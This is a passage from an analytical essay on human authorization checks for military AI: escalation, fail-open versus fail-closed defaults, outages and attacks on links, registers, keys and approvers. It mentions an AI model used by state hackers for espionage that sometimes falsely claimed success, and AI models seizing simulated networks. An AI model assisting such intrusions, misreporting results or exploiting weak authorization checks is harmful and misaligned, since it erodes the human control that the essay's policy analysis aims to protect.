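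Ships face shorter deadlines. A missile that skims the sea at 900 metres a second and comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away arrives in 28 seconds. Since 1980, the US Navy has had the Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot such missiles automatically. The captain authorizes the shots by deciding when to switch the gun to automatic. Machine-speed defence is therefore more than forty years old, and navies fitted it into the chain of command by making the decision earlier.

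These examples support the claim that a person can't approve every shot. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that there is no time for any check, which is false even in Michael's case. A signature test and a slow permission lookup by satellite take less than 0.6 seconds, which fits easily within the spare time in a 90-second engagement. Legal reasoning doesn't fit, but governments can do it years ahead.

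A short deadline also does not always persuade governments to give up human approval. A president deciding whether to answer a nuclear attack may have only minutes, and a wrong decision either way would be a disaster. The Pentagon nevertheless told The Philadelphia Inquirer that its policy is still to keep a human in the loop on every decision to use nuclear weapons, and that it has no plan to give the decision to AI. American officials evidently think the harm from a mistake can matter more than the time saved.

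Michael's examples also suggest an answer to his objection about exceptions. He argued that automated missile defence in space carries little risk, since the weapon only targets objects aimed at it. He said much the same of a laser that shoots down drones approaching a base full of sleeping soldiers, and added that the Pentagon was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. A rule could use the same features and, for instance, allow automatic fire at any incoming object with no people aboard. That would cover the missile, the drones and many weapons not yet invented, without having to list future uses.

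Some urgent cases will still fall outside any such class, and a state needs an emergency procedure for them. Michael is right that a commercial contract, which lawyers took months to negotiate, is a bad place for that procedure, but a government can amend its own rules overnight.

### Attacks on computer networks

The case for machine speed is now strongest in cyber operations. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations and broken into a few. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate no human team could match.

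AI attackers have improved a great deal since then. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for the newer model was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. The December tests had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The tests therefore show that an attack no longer has to pause for a human, but they don't measure how quickly a defender has to respond.

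If attackers do soon finish in seconds, the defenders facing the intruder who copies files at three in the morning would lose their three minutes of slack, and no official could approve anything in time. Their most urgent step would be to disconnect their own servers, which the ministry can authorize in advance for specified conditions. They would still need another office's permission to break into the foreign computer that receives the files, but they could stop the copying without doing so. Faster attacks therefore strengthen the case for automatic defence much more than the case for automatic retaliation.

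### Whether rivals will wait

In the memorandum, Trump says that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He may be right, but according to Anthropic, the hackers in the 2025 campaign stepped in at four to six points in each operation to approve steps such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in. They may not have trusted the AI, which sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. If so, attackers will probably drop these approvals as models become more reliable.

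Rival governments have another reason to keep some checks. A ruler whose automated army obeys anyone with access to the controls is in danger of a coup, so even a dictator will want strong authentication. But he has much less reason to test whether his own orders are legal. China has joined the United States, Britain and France in saying that humans will be involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

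An adversary who skipped the legal test would gain little speed over a democracy that had settled the legal questions beforehand, because the democracy's remaining check would take a fraction of a second. The adversary would gain more over one whose operators phoned a lawyer before each shot. Competition is therefore a good reason to remove slow checks from fast operations, but not to remove fast checks, or to remove slow checks from slow operations.

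### Whether the slower side loses

In a duel between a missile and an interceptor, the slower side almost always loses. War involves many other kinds of decision, and speed helps with some much more than others. Kreps considers speed necessary but not sufficient for a military advantage. She cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. Investigators found that the ship's Aegis air defence system had worked as designed but the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress.

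Automation doesn't remove the danger of hitting people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The system had classified the British jet as a missile. This danger is much smaller when firing at missiles in space, because there are hardly any people there.

The 2026 war with Iran provides the most recent evidence on the speed of targeting. The Maven software reportedly saved time in collecting and sorting information, and humans still made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

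Human approval could still become a bottleneck as the number of targets grows, unless more officers are assigned to it. If, for example, a campaign struck 1,000 targets a day and a legal officer spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 167 hours a day. That would require seven officers on duty at any time, or 21 working eight-hour shifts, which is a small number for a force able to strike 1,000 targets a day. But adding officers wouldn't shorten the ten-minute review of any one target, which matters if the target is about to drive away.

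Operations in which authorization was the slowest step are surprisingly hard to find. On 11 September 2001, slow communication caused most of the delay. In missile defence, a commander grants the authority to fire before the missile appears. Authorization is more likely to be the slowest step in strikes on people who will soon move. The clearest example so far is the delayed helicopter flight to the National Assembly in Seoul, but that delay was useful because the order behind the flight was illegal.

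### Accidental escalation

Even if speed wins battles, it may make wars more likely or harder to stop. Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that it may make them more likely. If autonomous weapons let one side win very quickly, each side has to fear losing before it can respond, which gives it a reason to strike first in a crisis. Supporters of machine-speed weapons can reply that a country with fast defences has less to fear from a surprise attack, so it can wait. That reply is convincing for a weapon that can only shoot down missiles, but weaker for a drone swarm that could also destroy the other side's airfields.

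Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, is more worried about wars that nobody chooses. In *Army of None* (2018) he describes how automated forces could react to each other so quickly that a small clash escalates before their commanders understand it. He calls this a flash war, after the "flash crash" in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* recounts how trading algorithms reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones index down over 9% in five minutes. Human investors made the fall worse by selling too.

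A simple calculation shows how fast automated forces could escalate a conflict. Suppose two such forces exchange fire, with one or the other replying every two seconds, and each reply is 20% larger than the attack it answers. After a minute, the 30th reply would be about 237 times the size of the first shot (1.2³⁰). Real forces would run out of ammunition or targets, but if an officer needed a minute to understand the situation, a war would already have started by then.

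An ordinary authorization check would not prevent this, because every reply might be a lawful act of self-defence under a valid order. The authorization itself has to contain a limit, and a slow check at that limit is useful because the delay interrupts the exchange. If each force had to get human approval after five replies, the exchange would pause after ten in total, when the latest reply was about six times the size of the first shot (1.2¹⁰).

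Stock exchanges use a similar device, the circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices move too fast. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes one for war. Treaties would require every military AI system to scale back offensive action when some measure of escalation, such as the number of combatants or the types of weapon in use, rose too quickly. Surveillance would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening. But nobody can halt fighting on all sides the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone. An aggressor could also stay just below the threshold, or use the pause to keep what it had already taken. The Center answers that the measure could include subtler kinds of aggression and the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. It also accepts that defenders might lose some early fights, but considers this worthwhile to avoid a much larger war.

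A country can limit its own automated weapons without waiting for a treaty. In a truly accidental spiral, each system fires only because the other did, so the shooting stops if one side pauses. A unilateral limit fails only against an enemy who means to attack, and the country can reduce that danger by applying the limit to its strikes on enemy forces but not to its missile defences.

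## When the check cannot be completed

An action that requires an authorization check depends on the service that performs the check. When that service fails, the action stops, even if the weapons and crews are ready and the orders are proper.

### The arithmetic of availability

A checking service with 99.9% availability is down for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A full authorization check may also need several services to be working at once. Suppose it needs a network link, a signature server, a permission database, a register of cabinet decisions and an AI model. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five are working 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵), and the check is down for about 44 hours a year.

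The total is lower if some failures have a shared cause, such as a power cut, because the outages overlap. If all five services always failed together, the total would be 8.8 hours again. Shared causes are much more dangerous for backups, because a backup that fails with the main system is useless.

Many weapons are less reliable than an authorization check with 99.9% availability. Suppose an army has 100 launchers, and each works 95% of the time. If they fail independently, about 95 are working at any moment, and adding the check barely changes that average. But when the check fails, all 100 launchers stop at once.

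How the downtime is spread over the year also matters. An availability of 99.9% could mean an outage of 86 seconds every day or a single outage of nearly nine hours. The defenders facing the network intruder have three minutes of slack, so they could wait out an 86-second outage and try again. The nine-hour outage would outlast both their slack and the four hours of slack before the drones have to leave for the city. In missile defence, with 15 seconds of slack, either pattern would block roughly one engagement in a thousand.

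If a military AI handles 10,000 orders a week and the authorization check is available 99.9% of the time, outages block ten orders in an average week. That is far fewer than the 390 false refusals in the earlier example. But if a year's downtime came in one night, it would block about 520 orders in a row. That night might well be unusually busy, because heavy use is a common cause of outages.

### Refuse, proceed or wait

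A system that cannot complete a check can refuse the order, carry it out, or keep waiting for an answer.

| Response | If the order was proper | If the order was unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse (fail closed) | Blocks a proper action until the service returns | Prevents the harm |
| Proceed (fail open) | Costs nothing | Allows the harm, as if there were no check |
| Wait (hang) | Delays a proper action, perhaps until it is useless | Delays the harm, and may or may not prevent it |

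To choose between refusing and proceeding, a designer needs to know the probability p that an order is unauthorized, the harm H from carrying out an unauthorized order, and the harm C from blocking a proper one. During an outage, refusing all orders (failing closed) causes an average harm of (1 − p) × C per order, and proceeding with all of them (failing open) causes p × H. Failing closed is therefore better when H is greater than C × (1 − p)/p.

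If one order in 10,000 is unauthorized, failing closed is better only when carrying out that order would be more than 9,999 times as harmful as blocking a proper one. An unauthorized fuel delivery is nowhere near that harmful, so a fuel depot should probably fail open. Proper orders to send armed drones into the country's own cities are very rare, so perhaps one such order in ten would be unauthorized. The threshold is then only 9 times, and human troops are available instead, so failing closed is clearly better. The share of orders that are unauthorized may also be higher during an outage, because some outages are deliberate.

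Failing open can also get more dangerous the longer it lasts. On 18 July 2025, part of Google's network lost contact with the system that directs its traffic. The network failed open and kept running with no effect on customers, according to Google's report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*. About 45 minutes after the first alert, the network's layout changed. The part that had lost contact couldn't adapt, and traffic began to back up. A military system that kept using its last known list of permissions would also work well at first and become riskier as the list went out of date.

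When a system waits for a check it can't complete, often nobody has chosen that behavior. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) reported that on 12 November 2020, many Mac users couldn't open their usual apps for several hours. When a user opens an app, the Mac may ask an Apple server whether the developer's certificate has been revoked. Apple had designed this check to fail open, so that the app would start if the Mac couldn't reach the server. But that day the server was overloaded rather than unreachable, and the Macs kept waiting for it. A developer quoted in The Next Web's *Apple defends the role of Gatekeeper after Mac app opening issue* found that blocking the connection to the server, or disconnecting from the internet, fixed the problem.

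Four days later Apple promised "strong protections against server failure" within a year, and a setting to let users opt out of the checks. The opt-out had still not appeared in March 2023, according to The Eclectic Light Company. Apple now describes the connection for a related check, which looks for known malware, as "resilient to server failures".

The usual remedy for hanging is a time limit, after which the system stops waiting and either refuses the request or proceeds without the check. In missile defence, a two-second limit would leave time to try another server, but a 30-second limit would exceed the 15 seconds of slack. A limit can also be too short. In Google's permission system Zanzibar, a 76-millisecond limit would cut off 1% of the lookups that need fresh data, even if no server crashed.

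### Two cloud outages

The best public records of failed checks come from cloud computing companies, which check permissions at very large scale and publish reports on their failures. The reported outages lasted hours and came from ordinary mistakes.

On 12 June 2025, a policy check took down much of Google Cloud. Google's full incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the failure to Service Control, part of the system that checks that each outside request is authorized and within the customer's quota. In May, engineers had added a quota check with a bug that would crash Service Control if it met a blank field. They released the code region by region as a precaution, but the bug stayed hidden because no policy used the new check yet. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's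 systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built a switch to turn off the new check, and they finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. But in the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database. Full recovery in one of these regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The outage also disabled the page where Google reports outages, so customers waited about an hour for the first official notice.

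In effect, Google ended the outage by manually making the system fail open. It then promised to redesign Service Control to "fail open" automatically, so that it can still serve requests when one of its checks fails. That is sensible for quotas, because a customer who exceeds a quota for an hour does little harm, but it would be reckless for checks on who may read a customer's files. The report doesn't specify whether the new design will treat the two differently. A military system that handled fuel quotas and permission to fire in one component would have the same problem, and a bug in the quota check could also block permission to fire.

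The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that October lasted longer. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, when a fault in an automated system erased the internet addresses of a database in northern Virginia. Many other services relied on that database, including some that check users' identities, and many customers had trouble signing in until 1:25 am. Servers that were already running kept running, but customers had trouble starting new ones until 1:50 pm, 14 hours after the outage began.

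The difference between running and new servers suggests checking an order only once, at the start, so that a later outage can't interrupt the operation. But then nobody can withdraw the permission halfway through. A common compromise is a permission that expires unless the system renews it, which fails if an outage prevents the renewal. During the AWS outage, credentials expired on some of the company's data-analysis servers. Automated software tried to replace the servers but couldn't start new ones, so customers couldn't use their data. AWS didn't finish repairing these systems until 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the original fault.

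AWS's support centre had a check that was designed to fail open, letting customers in if the system that looks up their accounts didn't respond properly. During the outage, that system responded with invalid data, and the centre locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Software can treat a wrong answer as no answer only if it can recognize that the answer is wrong, so a rule for outages won't prevent every false refusal that an outage causes.

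The outage also crippled the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. A ministry that kept its permission records in the same region, and planned to collect approvals over Signal if those records became unavailable, could have lost access to the records and Signal at the same time.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Expecting the United States to strike back, it put its air defences on their highest alert and moved missile launchers to positions around Tehran, but it did not close the city's airspace. A little over four hours later, one of the launchers shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from the city's main airport, killing all 176 people on board.

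Iran's investigators and the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) agree that the launcher's direction display was probably off by 105 degrees, so an aircraft leaving Tehran's airport appeared to be arriving from the direction of Iraq. The timeline below is Canada's and relies on Iranian records for the crucial minute.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
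| 06:12 | The airliner takes off with civilian and military clearance |
| 06:13:56 | The launcher's operator detects it and probably takes it for a cruise missile |
| 06:14:19 | He reports the target to a coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner hits the ground |

OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* quotes Iran's investigators on the country's rule for this situation, which was that operators who cannot reach the centre and have no command to fire "are not authorised to fire". The operator who shot down Flight 752 waited 20 seconds and fired anyway. A general in charge of the force later said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

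The evidence for this account is incomplete. Canadian government investigators couldn't confirm that the operator made the call. They found nothing to contradict Iran's statement that he fired without approval, and thought it very unlikely that he had authority to fire on his own. They found no evidence of jamming. If the link did fail, they thought the most likely cause was overload, with more messages that night than the network could carry or the people at the other end could handle. Iran never said whether there was a backup channel.

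The Canadian team also rejected Iran's attempt to blame the disaster solely on a junior operator's disobedience, an explanation that obviously served the government's interests. Nine flights had left the same airport earlier that night, and the operator's commanders should have noticed from his reports that his display was wrong. Senior officials had chosen to keep the airspace open with launchers on alert beside an international airport.

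When the operator lost contact, he lost his only source of permission and, more importantly, his best chance of learning what he was aiming at. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board recorded in its *Factual Report* (2020) that an air defence coordination centre had cleared the flight for departure about 20 minutes before the launch, so somebody in the air defence system knew that an airliner was about to take off. The Canadian team couldn't establish whether that information reached the launcher or its immediate commanders.

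### Rules that people break under threat

If Iran's account is right, the rule was meant to fail closed but failed open in practice. Attackers usually try to destroy air defence launchers first, so the operator probably believed that the object on his screen might be about to kill him and his crew. He couldn't tell whether the centre was busy or had been bombed, so he didn't know whether anybody would reply in time. Colonel Kim couldn't get a clear answer either, and he held back, but he was at a desk in Seoul and not under attack. People are least likely to obey a fail-closed rule when they think that obeying it will get them killed, and that is also when communications are most likely to break down.

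One case can't show how often this happens. Other Iranian crews on alert that night may have lost contact too and held their fire, in which case nobody would have investigated them.

Nothing physically stopped the operator from firing. A coded lock like those on nuclear weapons, with the coordination centre holding the code, would have saved the airliner. But if real cruise missiles had been coming, the same lock would have disabled every launcher whose crew couldn't get through to the centre because of Iran's own message traffic. Commanders therefore have a good reason to rely on a rule instead of a lock, even though they know that a frightened crew may break the rule.

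A less absolute rule might have been easier to obey. The launcher's error changed the direction in which the target appeared to be flying, but should not have changed its apparent speed or whether it appeared to be climbing, according to missile experts who advised the Government of Canada. An airliner taking off climbs, while a cruise missile close to its target usually flies level or descends. A crew that has lost contact could be allowed to fire only at fast objects that aren't climbing, which would still let it defend itself against most real attacks. It is uncertain whether this would have worked in Tehran, because the investigators didn't know how precisely that launcher showed altitude.

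The choice of default will matter more if software replaces the crew. Human crews sometimes break rules, both good and bad, so the written default only partly determines what happens. Software that works as designed will follow the default every time. An automated launcher with Iran's rule would have held its fire until the network recovered, whether the object was an airliner or a missile.

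## Attacks on authorization systems in war

Software follows its default every time, so an enemy who learns the default can trigger it on purpose. An authorization check with 99.9% availability would rarely fail by accident during a battle, but an enemy will try to make it fail then.

If the system fails closed, an enemy can stop 100 launchers from firing by disabling the one service that clears their orders, perhaps without killing anyone, instead of making something like 100 successful strikes. If the system fails open, a foreign enemy could slip in false orders or hope that unsupervised weapons hit the wrong things, but it would usually prefer to stop the launchers from firing. The person with the most to gain from unchecked weapons is someone who already commands them but has no legal right to use them as he wants. Failing open may therefore be the best default against a foreign attack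 but the wrong one against a coup.

### Four targets

An authorization check depends on communication links, registers of who holds which office, signing keys, and the people who approve orders. An enemy can attack any of these to block proper orders or get false ones accepted.

| Target | To block proper orders | To get false orders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Jam or cut them | Resend an old order, if orders carry no date or number |
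| Registers | Erase them | Change who appears to hold an office |
| Signing keys | Destroy them, or force their owner to revoke them | Copy them and sign orders |
| Approvers | Kill them or cut them off | Threaten, bribe or deceive them |

Defenders notice a blocked authorization check almost immediately, but they may trust a corrupted one for weeks because it keeps returning results. Armies publish little about attacks on their own authorization systems, and the best-documented cases come from civilian systems that do similar jobs.

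### Links: the Viasat attack

At 3:02 am UTC on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, hostile traffic from modems inside Ukraine began to flood part of KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Starting at about 4:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over some 45 minutes. The network eventually lost tens of thousands of modems, including most of those that had been active in Ukraine, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022).

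The intruder had entered the network's management system through a misconfigured remote-access device, then sent the modems legitimate commands that overwrote key data in their memory. Viasat largely stabilized the network within hours and fully stabilized it within days, but many customers' modems still couldn't connect. A factory reset would repair them, but Viasat often found it quicker to send new ones, and it had shipped nearly 30,000 by 30 March.

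Accounts of the military effect differ. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022), blames Russian military intelligence for the attack and records a loss of military communications at the start of the war. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, quotes Ukrainian official Victor Zhora describing a "huge loss in communications". Zhora later played down the effect on the army, which had other channels. Viasat says the attack did not affect the government users it managed directly. Army units may still have lost service, because Viasat sold the consumer service through distributors and didn't usually deal with the final customers.

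Viasat's modems apparently carried out the commands because they came from the right part of the network. Requiring two engineers to approve any command to more than, say, 1,000 modems could have protected the link. The intruder might have got around this check, but it would have made the attack harder. The delay would have mattered little to Viasat, since routine maintenance can wait a few minutes.

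An army can also lose a communications link without an enemy attack. In October 2026, Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, stopped holding a connection for Ukrainian units when terminals moved above a certain speed. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) reported dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds and cancelled missions. A 20-second dropout would exceed the 15 seconds of slack in the missile defence example. Service on the move returned within days, but a formal limit of 160 km/h remained, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone*.

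A month later, soldiers told Cook (2026) for *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that the limit was still in place and that some drones could fly at only half their former speed. Elon Musk denied responsibility and said that the use of Starshield was up to the US government. President Zelensky said SpaceX had denied that there were any restrictions. The Ukrainians could not establish who had made the decision that grounded their drones. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that this will become common, because commercial operators' software determines in milliseconds which users stay connected, under rules written months earlier. It recommends that contracts require a record of each such decision and the authority behind it.

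### Registers: Ukraine's Ministry of Justice

On 19 December 2024, hackers attacked the Ukrainian Ministry of Justice, which runs about 60 state databases, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. The ministry suspended all its registers for security reasons, as Bereziuk reported in *Unified State Register services are back up and running after cyberattack*, so part of the outage was deliberate. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, said its main suspect was a hacker group in Russian military intelligence, and it investigated the attack as a war crime.

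The ministry restored the registers in stages. The register of powers of attorney, which records who may sign for someone else, returned on 30 December after 11 days, according to NV's *Ministry of Justice restores three key registers after cyberattack* (2024). Ukrinform's *Justice Ministry finalizing recovery of databases after Russian cyberattack* reported that online registration of births and marriages resumed on 4 January and the register of companies on 9 January. The property register returned with the last group on 20 January, but notaries still had only limited access while officials entered the backlog, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Work of Ministry of Justice's registers fully restored after Russian cyberattack* (2025). The last group also included the register that comes closest to recording who may hold power, a list of people covered by Ukraine's "purification of power" law,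 which bars certain former officials from public office.

Property sales failed closed. Nobody could buy, sell or take a long lease on real estate without the register, and most transactions stopped, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025). Notaries carried out some other acts during the outage, and the ministry arranged for them to enter these afterwards, within five business days. This difference makes sense because a house sold twice is much harder to sort out than a late entry in a register of wills.

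Fighting at the front did not depend on these databases. But an AI that looked up every order in a central register would depend on that register, and 11 days is far longer than even the four hours of slack in the example of armed drones in a city.

The ministry said that no data had been lost. A different intruder might have changed a few entries and left everything running, with no outage to warn anyone. In a military register, one false appointment made this way would let an impostor's orders through and block the real commander's. Baker McKenzie advised property owners to check their entries once the register was back and to keep their title documents ready. Property owners can do this because they have their own papers.

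### Keys: the DigiNotar breach

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, files in which a trusted body vouches that a public key belongs to a particular website or person. An intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and thought it had contained the problem. It had missed one for google.com, which was discovered on 28 August. By then someone had used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

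*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012), the investigation for the Dutch government, identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers, and somebody had tampered with the logs stored on them, so a log with no trace of false certificates was not evidence that none had been issued. The intruder could also have made certificates that matched genuine ones, including their serial numbers. Under the technical standards, the only remedy was to revoke every certificate the affected servers had issued.

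The Dutch state used those certificates for tax assessments, its national login system and entries in the land register. Revoking them all immediately would have stopped many of these services, but leaving them in place meant any undiscovered false certificate would still work. On 3 September the government announced that it could not guarantee the security of its own websites. It took over DigiNotar's operations and gradually moved to other suppliers. Officials more or less told citizens to go back to pen and paper, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

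Microsoft had by then decided to make Windows reject all DigiNotar certificates, including those for government use (Forstrom, *Microsoft updates Security Advisory 2607712*). The Dutch government asked it to delay the update so that organizations could replace their certificates (Computerwoche, *Microsoft patches SSL security threat*). The update went out on 6 September everywhere except the Netherlands, and a further automatic update followed on 13 September, according to a post by Van Straten (2011) on a Dutch security forum.

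The Netherlands therefore chose to fail open for about a week. In SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* (2013), the law professor Nico van Eijk objected that the arrangement with Microsoft had no clear legal basis and that ministers never explained how they had weighed the risks. The choice was probably reasonable, since the only large attack found was aimed at Iranians' email, and stopping everything would certainly have caused disruption. Notaries and bailiffs wanted more time and challenged the telecoms regulator's order to revoke their certificates in court, but they lost.

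An army would have a harder choice if an enemy stole its signing key. The enemy could sign orders that the army's weapons would accept until the army revoked the key. But revoking it would also make the weapons reject the rightful commander's orders until they received a new key, and the enemy might be jamming the links needed to deliver it.

### Approvers

When authorization requires k of n approvers, an enemy must remove n − k + 1 of them to block it or control k of them to forge it. If any two of five approvers are enough, the enemy must remove four to block authorization or control two to forge it. Requiring four of five reverses these numbers.

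Removing fewer people still causes delay. In the earlier example of the network intruder, the chance of getting two approvals from five officials in time falls from 75% to 43% if the enemy kills or cuts off two of the five.

### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest natural experiment on what armies do when an enemy keeps cutting the link between a weapon and its operator. The pilot of a typical small attack drone uses this link to watch the drone's camera feed, steer it, and call off the attack at any moment. Both sides jam these links constantly, and many drones crash before they reach a target.

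One response has been to let the drone finish the attack alone. The pilot finds a target, confirms it and locks on, and software then steers the drone to it even if the link fails. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the American think tank CSIS, found that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

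These figures come from interviews rather than a trial. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and several people from different organizations, some of whom presumably sell the software, agreed that the numbers were right. The baseline is also uncertain. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, and an official quoted in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gave the same range for manually controlled drones in 2024. Against that baseline, the improvement would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times, rather than the three to four times in CSIS's summary.

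CSIS's interviewees also reported that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the reported hit rates, since a 12% chance per drone means an average of about eight drones per hit and a 75% chance means about 1.3. But both claims probably come from the same people, so they may not be independent evidence.

Besides jamming, drones missed because pilots were often inexperienced, hills blocked the signal, targets moved, and the video could arrive two or three seconds late. The software helps with all of these problems, so the figures don't isolate the gain from surviving a cut link. The overall gain was evidently large enough for armies to want the software. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale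 use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range ones.

Most of these drones take over the steering, but a human still decides whether to strike. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports Ukraine's position that a person must make that decision. On one widely used system, someone must also enter a PIN before each mission to activate the targeting function, which makes a captured drone less useful to the enemy. Both steps happen before jamming can interfere. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and travels at, say, 20 metres a second flies without operator control for at most 50 seconds.

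Nobody can call the drone back during those 50 seconds, even if a bus pulls up beside the tank. The software also now partly determines the target. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that if he places the marker near a car, the software moves it onto the car.

Other units have kept the human connected by attaching the drone to a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind it and carries no radio signal to jam. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the analyst Kateryna Bondar called this a much simpler solution than AI. Manufacturers claim ranges of up to 40 or 50 kilometres, although the weight of the cable means the drone can carry less explosive. By September 2026, such drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*). An army under heavy jamming can therefore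 keep live human control, at least at short range.

Cables don't work for the Shahed drones that Russia sends hundreds of kilometres to Kyiv. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in December 2026 that jamming now stops Shaheds guided by GPS or radio from finding their targets in the city. Russia has switched to drones that guide themselves, and they hit Kyiv practically "at random", he wrote in a post reported by UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. Russian drones killed at least nine people there on 2 December. Beskrestnov is hardly neutral, and Russia was bombing Ukrainian cities long before the switch. But if he is right, jamming made the attacks less controlled without ending them, as expected of weapons that fail open.

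CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, judged that no one had yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, one that could do everything from planning its route to choosing its target, though Russia had come closest.

### Why vulnerable command systems push authority downwards

Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) and *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), by former missile launch officer Bruce Blair, argued that nuclear planners worried too much about whether missiles would survive a first strike and too little about whether anyone could still order their use. Leaders, headquarters and communication lines were fewer and more fragile than the missiles.

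They argue that leaders can delegate authority to local commanders only while communications still work. If leaders expect an attack to cut communications, they have to either delegate before it arrives, based on a warning that may be false, or launch before communications fail. An enemy who sees authority being delegated may take it as preparation for war and do the same. Bracken compared the political leadership to a safety catch that holds back many triggers further down the chain of command, so destroying it might release the weapons instead of disabling them.

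A rough calculation shows why a crisis matters so much to the decision to delegate authority. Let r be the chance that leaders lose contact with a unit before sending it an order it needs, and C the harm if it then can't act. Let s be the chance that a unit with delegated authority uses it wrongly, and H the resulting harm. Delegation is worthwhile when r × C is greater than s × H. If wrongful use is ten times as harmful as failing to act, and has a chance of one in 1,000, delegation is worthwhile only when r is above 1%. In peacetime r might be 0.01%, and in a crisis 10%. But commanders are also more likely to make mistakes in a crisis, when they are tired and frightened. If s rises tenfold as well, the threshold rises to 10%, and the expected harm is the same with or without delegation.

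One advantage of delegation is that an enemy who knows local commanders can respond on their own has less reason to attack the leadership. (A later section covers how nuclear states have used authority granted in advance.) Governments can also lower r by protecting their communications, as the National Guard did with its cables, which reduces their need to delegate. So a fragile authorization check can weaken control over force, because the people who depend on it will arrange to act without it.

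### Cutting the lines on purpose

Insiders can also seize power by exploiting rules that transfer authority when a leader cannot govern. On 18 August 1991, Soviet hardliners cut the telephone lines to the villa in Crimea where President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday, leaving him unable to contradict them. The next day his vice president, Gennady Yanayev, announced that he was taking over because Gorbachev was too ill to govern. The constitution allowed this when a president could not do the job. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament.

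Automated forces might carry out an order that would make a human officer hesitate. Suppose armed drones need the cabinet's approval to enter a city, but the president's order is enough if no minister answers within 30 minutes. A president could then avoid the cabinet just by shutting down the ministers' phones for half an hour. Colonel Kim would probably have asked why nobody could reach the ministers, but software that checks only whether 30 minutes have passed would let the drones go.

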